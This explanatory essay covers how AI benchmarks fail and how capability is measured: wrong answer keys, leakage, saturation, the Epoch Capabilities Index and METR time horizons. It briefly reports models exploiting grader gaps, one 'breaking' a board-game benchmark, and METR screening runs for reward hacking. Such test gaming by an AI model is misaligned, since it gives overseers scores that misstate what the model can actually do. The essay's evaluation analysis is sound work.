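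Graders can also accept wrong work. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes a public test set that passes some incorrect solutions. Models sometimes find such gaps. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra discovered a creative way to break an Epoch AI board-game benchmark.

Human graders can judge work that has no single right answer. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users choose the better of two chatbot replies. But people are slow and inconsistent, and they may prefer the more pleasing reply to the more accurate one. Developers can also influence which results the public sees. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

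Open Problems uses both methods. A program called a verifier checks the proposed solution, and a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the total. According to the benchmark's changelog, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. Deciding who solved a problem has also been difficult. In August, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because one of the people involved said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

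Another option is to require a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does this for 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. This lets a benchmark ask for a proof rather than a mathematical object. Epoch AI decided against using Lean for Open Problems, partly because some problems are hard to express in Lean and partly because Epoch wanted to test mathematical skill separately from skill at writing Lean.

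### Private questions

Questions that developers can read may end up in training data, so FrontierMath publishes only 12 of its 338 problems. However, outsiders can't check the unpublished problems for mistakes, and a developer can still have access to some of them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in that tier, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Comparing a model's results on the two groups can help show whether access gave it an advantage, but with so few problems the comparison would reveal only a large one.

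Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but the evidence is weak because they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. The finding is also about saturation rather than leakage. A private benchmark can saturate simply because models get better, and its scores are then more believable than those of a public one.

Answers to Open Problems can't leak, because the problems are unsolved. But Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI has bought access. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, whereas a company with the verifiers could check many more attempts. A solution found this way would still be new mathematics, but it would be poor evidence of how a model performs in a few tries.

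### Limits on cost and tools

Some designers give every model the same modest budget and the same software, which makes results comparable. Others let each developer use whatever works best, which gives a closer measure of what the model can do. ARC Prize does both. In its contests, entrants run their systems without internet access on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the spending limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Its tests of commercial models cost far more, such as $26,098 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7%.

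Software accounted for most of the difference in Astra's case. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted software preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for these two settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI turned both settings on.

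*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the ARC-AGI-3 results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard software and 97.5% with its adapter. That gap is larger than the one between Argon and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with the standard software. A forecast about ARC-AGI-3 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software.

| Benchmark and conditions | Earlier result | Best result reported by early December 2026 |
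|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 24.03% (2025 winner) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen) |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | None | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted software | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 per problem | None | 3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

On FrontierMath Erdős, 3% means two problems out of 68, and the four other AIs that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none. Their fixed list of problems and fixed budget give a count of failures, which news of individual breakthroughs lacks. But a limit in dollars becomes looser as AI gets cheaper. Stewart puts the fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $300 in late 2027 would buy what about $3,900 bought in late 2026, so scores could rise without any improvement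 in the best models.

Open Problems has no row in the table because Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for it. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it, because a later model that solves it has discovered nothing new. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Anthropic's model Claude had found. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so nobody knows how many a model could solve.

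### Wrong answer keys

If some answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model loses points for answering those questions correctly, and the highest score it can honestly reach is below 100%. Even careful designers make many such mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After mathematicians checked them, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June and removed 12, a total of 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, the models' rankings stayed broadly the same but their scores rose. A forecast that some model will reach 75% on FrontierMath therefore has to name the version.

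A common way to make a benchmark harder is to keep only the questions that current models fail. This also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because models are marked wrong on nearly all of them. Humanity's Last Exam applied this filter using the leading models of the time. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 70% of the 950 sound questions but are marked wrong on all 50 bad ones. The filter removes 665 sound questions and leaves 285, along with the 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 15%. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers.

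A benchmark's answer key may have errors if strong models from different developers all stop improving at about the same score. A more specific sign is that these models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. Experts can fix the benchmark by re-checking the questions, correcting or removing the bad ones, and re-grading old answers. They should include some questions that models "passed", because checking only the failures misses errors that raise scores. Stanford University (2025) describes flawed questions both promoting weak models and penalising better ones.

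### A worked example

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the answer key is wrong on 6% of them. This rate is realistic. Gema and colleagues re-checked MMLU, a 2020 test of 57 school and professional subjects that has since saturated, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained errors.

Thirty of the benchmark's 500 answer keys are wrong, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 470, or 94%. A model that scores 485, or 97%, must have matched at least 15 wrong keys. It may have seen the answers in training or share the question writers' misconceptions.

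Now suppose that one model scores 91% and the next scores 93%. Treating the questions as a random sample of those the designers could have written, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The standard error is 1.28 percentage points for the older model and 1.14 for the newer one. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.28² + 1.14²), or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the improvement is 2 ± 3.4 points, or −1.4 to 5.4. Two equally good models would differ by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time. The test would need roughly 1,400 questions for a 2-point gap to be statistically significant.

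Small changes in how people run a test can also move a score by more than 2 points. Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration, according to the news site The Decoder. Repeating a run can change which questions a model gets right. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 private Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

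Results for individual questions contain more information than the totals. Suppose both models gave the right answer to all 30 questions with wrong keys, and so lost those points. The older model then made 15 real mistakes and the newer one made 5. If these were all on different questions, the newer model did better on 15 questions and worse on 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. Someone who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the move from 91% to 93% is noise or means that the newer model makes a third as many real mistakes.

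### Leaked questions

A question has leaked if a model saw it, usually with its answer, during training. The most direct sign of a leak is that the model does better on the published questions than on new ones that the same people wrote in the same way. Rewording leaked questions may also lower scores. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Such shifts only suggest a leak, since a model that never saw the questions could also be sensitive to their wording.

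Leakage can also show up when researchers compare many benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores, using ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Of the nine that Zhu could check, six showed signs of working differently for models released at different times, after allowing for the models' overall capability. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could a change in what developers train for. Dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998). But Zhu used the scale to adjust AI prices for quality, and the adjustment for rising capability shrank by about half under two of three statistical treatments.

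When benchmark questions leak, designers usually replace them and keep the new ones private. They can also change some of the questions at regular intervals, so that a leak affects only one edition.

### Training aimed at the test

Keeping a benchmark's questions private does not stop developers from training a model on thousands of similar ones. In ARC's grids, numbers stand for colours, and models have named the correct colours in their reasoning without being told which number meant which colour. They had evidently been trained on ARC puzzles. This is legal and common, but it makes their scores weaker evidence of how they handle unfamiliar problems.

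Results from the ARC-AGI-2 contest suggest that a system can do moderately well on a test of general reasoning and be useless for anything else. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. The winning private score in the 2025 contest was 24%, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described as a new record. The two leaderboards use different puzzles, so this comparison is rough.

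Stronger entries are harder to interpret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, on the public leaderboards. The system uses a general-purpose open model with 176 billion parameters. Several AI agents write and test small programs for each grid puzzle, and in the games they record confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the contest's hardware and trained some versions by reinforcement learning. The score therefore reflects both keeping notes on hypotheses, which should be useful in many settings, and compressing a model for one kind of graphics card, which has little to do with reasoning.

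The main sign of this kind of training is that a model does much better on one benchmark than its results on similar but less famous benchmarks would predict. The remedy is a new format, as when ARC Prize moved from grids to games, although GPT-6 Astra's rapid rise shows that a new format may not last long either. The first scores on a new benchmark are especially useful because developers haven't yet had time to train for it.

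### Plain success

Sometimes a benchmark stops separating models because they have learned to do the task. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2019, in early 2021. When models have learned the task, they also score highly on new questions in other formats, and most of their remaining "mistakes" are errors in the answer key. The benchmark can still serve as a quick check that a new model hasn't got worse.

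Designers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, and the ARC series shows how quickly they may need to. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that ARC-AGI-1 was effectively solved. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Each version measures something different, so scores from different versions can't be joined into a single trend without further assumptions.

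Replacing individual problems can also distort a benchmark's record. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved one of the Open Problems for the first time, in the lowest tier. Epoch AI later removed that problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. The removal may well have been right, but if people look harder at a problem's importance after AI has solved it, the record will understate what AI has done.

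### How common these failures are

The main study of saturation is the one by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues. They took 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers, added widely cited ones from research papers, and narrowed the list to 60 that had clear scoring and enough results. For each they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

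and SE is the standard error of the difference. If the top five models have almost the same score, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as saturated, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on one assumption. The study calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. A 500-question test then counts as having about 22 questions. If the best model scores 93% on it and the fifth best 91%, the index is 0.94, or "very high" saturation. With the full 500 questions, the index is 0.26, or "low". In the study's own check, switching to the full number of questions left the benchmarks in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

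The index also doesn't test whether scores are near the top of the scale. A benchmark on which five models all scored 12% would count as saturated, although the paper's preferred term for that case is "stagnated", and better models could make the benchmark useful again. "Nearly half" is therefore best read as the share of benchmarks on which the leading models were hard to tell apart.

The study's evidence is stronger for some causes of saturation than for others. It found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks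 resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and the study cites ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. The study appeared in February 2026, ten months before the 91.25% result on ARC-AGI-2.

Other reviews have looked at construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports on a 2025 review in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks. Almost all the benchmarks had weaknesses that undermined the conclusions people drew from them. This result is too broad to help anyone choose between benchmarks, because a missing definition and a wrong answer key can both count as weaknesses.

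Reviews of individual benchmarks are more useful for that. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which sorts benchmarks into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". A forecaster can look up a benchmark there before writing a question about it, but a verified benchmark can still saturate within a year. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. A forecast that runs to 2034 also needs a way to connect today's benchmarks to the ones that will replace them.

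## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A capability index links old benchmarks to new ones by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

### Item response theory

Suppose Ann scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. The percentages alone don't show who is the better student, because each depends on both the student and the exam. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together.

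It starts from the odds of success, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. When a student's ability C equals a question's difficulty D, the odds are even. Each extra point of ability then multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^α. If p is the chance of a right answer,

p / (1 − p) = e^(α(C − D)),

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch AI uses this formula with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions, so p becomes the model's expected score. One model can therefore score very differently on different tests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath's private problems.

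The slope α depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one needs to improve only a little to do nearly all of them, so the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, justifies the curve differently. It assumes that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and it uses the S-shape to smooth the corners where the line flattens. Real benchmarks don't fit the curve exactly, partly because guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%.

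### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, and a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

Taking logarithms of the odds gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D). For a score of 73%, the left side is 1, so the third model is 1/0.1 = 10 points above the easy test's difficulty. For 27%, it is −1, so the same model is 10 points below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is thus 20 points harder than the easy one. The old model's capability equals the easy test's difficulty and the new model's equals the hard test's, so the new model is 20 points more capable. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 12% on the hard test, which could be checked by running the model on that test.

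An error in the score of a model that links two tests also distorts comparisons between other models. If the third model had seen the easy test's answers and scored 88%, the calculation would put it 20 points above that test, and the gap between the old and new models would grow from 20 points to 30, even though their own scores hadn't changed. One leaked benchmark distorts the index less when many models link each pair of tests.

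In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these they had to estimate 255 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

The links between benchmarks are weakest among the hardest ones. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve relating capability to score is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. If it assumed that newer models were better, forecasters couldn't use the index as evidence that they were.

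### Why the scale needs two anchors

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty changes none of the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged, because α(C − D) stays the same. The index's zero point and unit size are therefore conventions that its builders have to choose.

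Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap of 0.84 between the two models becomes 20 points, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51 on the original scale, which converts to about 147 and matches the score Epoch AI later published for it.

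If new test results showed a larger gap between the two anchor models, both would keep their scores and every other model's score would change. New data can also shift the score of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by 11 November 2026 Stewart was giving it 169. A question such as "Will any model score 190 by 2028?" therefore has to specify which edition of the index counts. It would be safer to ask about the gap between two models' scores in the same edition.

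### A worked example

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the first of the grid-puzzle tests, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × (150 − 145.4))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 72%.

The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026.

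| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

(With the slope rounded to 0.21, the formula gives 24% rather than Epoch AI's 25% for ARC-AGI at 140.)

Between ECI scores of 140 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does. A model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At the top of the scale, WeirdML separates models better. Fable 5.2's five-point ECI lead over Astra corresponds to about four percentage points on WeirdML, so that benchmark is still somewhat useful for comparing the two. On ARC-AGI, the same lead corresponds to only half a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

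### What the Bayesian version added

In November 2026 Epoch AI began calculating the index with a Bayesian model. The old method found a single best value for each model and benchmark. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to better justify the index's uncertainty and to compare models directly.

Epoch AI uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the data to work out how probable each one is. It draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the scores well turn up more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability across these sets. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so there is a 90% chance that the model's true capability lies within it if the index's assumptions are right.

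Epoch AI can compare two models by counting how often each ranks higher. Stewart reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score, Epoch AI assumes that real scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of

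2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), converts it into ECI points and shows how precisely one score locates a model. Suppose σ_b is 0.1 for both benchmarks in the example. Near a difficulty of 145, one ARC-AGI score locates a model to within about 2 points and one WeirdML score to within 5. For a model at 174, the figures are about 19 and 9. The fit therefore gives more weight to whichever benchmarks are informative at a model's level.

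*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does a similar calculation for FrontierMath's hardest tier. It estimates that a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post warns that its curves rest on very simple assumptions.

Scores near the ends of the scale also affect which models the index includes. Ho and colleagues accepted any model with scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, though a model that qualifies keeps its other scores. A model too strong for nearly all current benchmarks would therefore get no ECI until someone built harder ones.

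Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticises the index's dependence on this choice. On the ARC-AGI curve in the example above, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of 178, whereas 99% corresponds to 167. A model's other scores will limit the effect, but the strongest models have the largest number of perfect scores.

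The credible intervals don't account for selective reporting or for training aimed at particular benchmarks. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by using its own tests and independent leaderboards. It has some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, so the index may make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. The intervals also assume that one number can describe a model's capability.

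### Other indexes

Anthropic publishes its own version of ECI, usually abbreviated to AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, AECI first appeared with the model Claude Mythos Preview and combines Epoch AI's method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic released the results only as a plot, so the statistician read the values off it. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, says the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the links between the two sets are weak, and the notes warn against comparing AECI with ECI directly.

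Anthropic can add difficult tests to AECI as soon as the existing ones become too easy for its models. But Anthropic chooses the tests itself, and outsiders can't recalculate the scores. METR has still used AECI to check whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

AECI can also show what other measures miss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares it with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which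 should make it the better model, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs every model on the same benchmarks with the same software (Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*). This avoids the gaps and mixed testing conditions in Epoch AI's data, and anyone can see how the total is calculated.

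However, an average of percentages rises more slowly as scores approach 100%. A plain average of WeirdML and ARC-AGI would rise by about 34 percentage points as a model's ECI rose from 140 to 150, but by only 5 or 6 as it rose from 164 to 174. Artificial Analysis therefore has to replace benchmarks as they saturate, and averages over the new and old benchmarks aren't comparable. Its index is probably the better tool for choosing a model this month, while ECI is better for following progress over several years.

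### One ability or several

In the ECI formula, higher capability raises the expected score on every benchmark. If one dimension were enough to describe capability, the more capable of two test-takers would score higher on every test, apart from noise.

Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, and many AI models show the reverse. A single score per test-taker cannot account for both patterns. One extension of the index therefore adds human baselines and scores every test-taker on four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and answering older question sets. In a fit from the summer of 2026, frontier models scored above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but on abstract reasoning they were level with skilled generalists and below experts.

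The four-ability version needs more data than anyone has, as only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The ability to answer older question sets is especially uncertain, because nobody has run the tests that best define it on current frontier models.

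AI models differ less from each other than from people, but they too have different strengths. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some subjects, on the same scale as the general one. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra on the general index but scored 167 in software engineering, so the general ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted a model for programming.

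Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability should.

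The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to visual tests and FrontierMath's hardest problems. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so the component was named "Claudiness". The component was only slightly larger than those found in random data, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar models. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern with another method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its general capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a visual one.

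The post offers two explanations for why a single component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

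This difference affects what a forecast of a high ECI implies. In a deep world, a model with an ECI of 200 should also be good at work that no developer trained it for. In a contingent world, the score describes only the kinds of work that developers have paid to improve, and general progress could end if the investment did. A benchmark of something truly unusual would help tell the two worlds apart, but outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what is in the training data.

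### How much of the general factor is release date

Model rankings are strongly correlated across benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. If developers improved two unrelated skills every year, the two would be almost perfectly correlated across ten years of models, even though they would be uncorrelated among models released in the same month. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025.

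Zhu measured the effect with factor analysis, which uses only the variation that benchmarks share. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release date alone explained about half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.505).

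Zhu then removed the part of every benchmark score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. This fell just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand, so Zhu reported the test as failed, although a miss of 0.1 points makes little difference. A general factor remains after allowing for release date, but it is weaker.

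Much of the date-related half is real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods, and progress over time is what a forecaster wants to predict. The adjustment matters more for comparing models released at about the same time, where the raw correlations make a single number look more informative than it is.

Size can have a similar effect. Kearns studied open models, whose parameter counts are public, and found that the dominant factor mostly reflected size. Kearns then proposed a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on components like those in the Claudiness analysis.

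Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. Zhu applied the standard rules and found one, but cites earlier work that found three among 29 models and eight among 60. Zhu explains that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping a factor as on the data. Counting factors is therefore a poor way to settle whether capability is one thing.

### Predicting scores that the index has not seen

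A more practical test is to see how well an index predicts results that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But the index was calculated partly from those scores, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, using three factors instead of one reduced squared error by only 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the total variation is 1. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. The data therefore have more than one dimension, but the extra ones add little to predictions of how language models will do on similar tests. The four-ability model improved predictions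 much more, though its data included people, whom a single dimension describes badly.

The best evidence for the single number is that it predicts a different kind of measurement, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a published time horizon to fit a formula linking the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across 18 benchmarks. The figure for FrontierMath was 97%, but it was based on only about ten models, too few to be strong evidence.

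ECI scores and time horizons both rise with release date, which makes a close fit easier to get. Ho and colleagues also chose their test models at random rather than using the newest, so their test doesn't show how well the fit predicts models beyond the known range. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Only results from later models can show whether that relationship lasts.

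## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work, a unit everyone knows, whereas five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean little to anyone who doesn't work with it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the use of a familiar unit "capability anchoring" and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example. Anchoring makes the measure somewhat narrower, because a horizon needs tasks with known human times, while the index can use any benchmark that enough models have been tested on.

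### How METR measures a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks from three collections called HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. The researchers added SWAA, a set of short software tasks, to measure models from before 2023. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

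METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

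METR staff then choose the software that surrounds the model and adjust it on a small practice set. They run the model six independent times on each task in the main set, then check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without doing the task as intended. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to re-score them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

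Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

This formula is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

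METR's original figures for GPT-5, for example, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The second column of the table gives the resulting success rates. The third column uses a different curve through the same 50% point, on which the chance of success halves with every 137 minutes added to the task.

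| Human time for the task | METR's logistic curve | Halving curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

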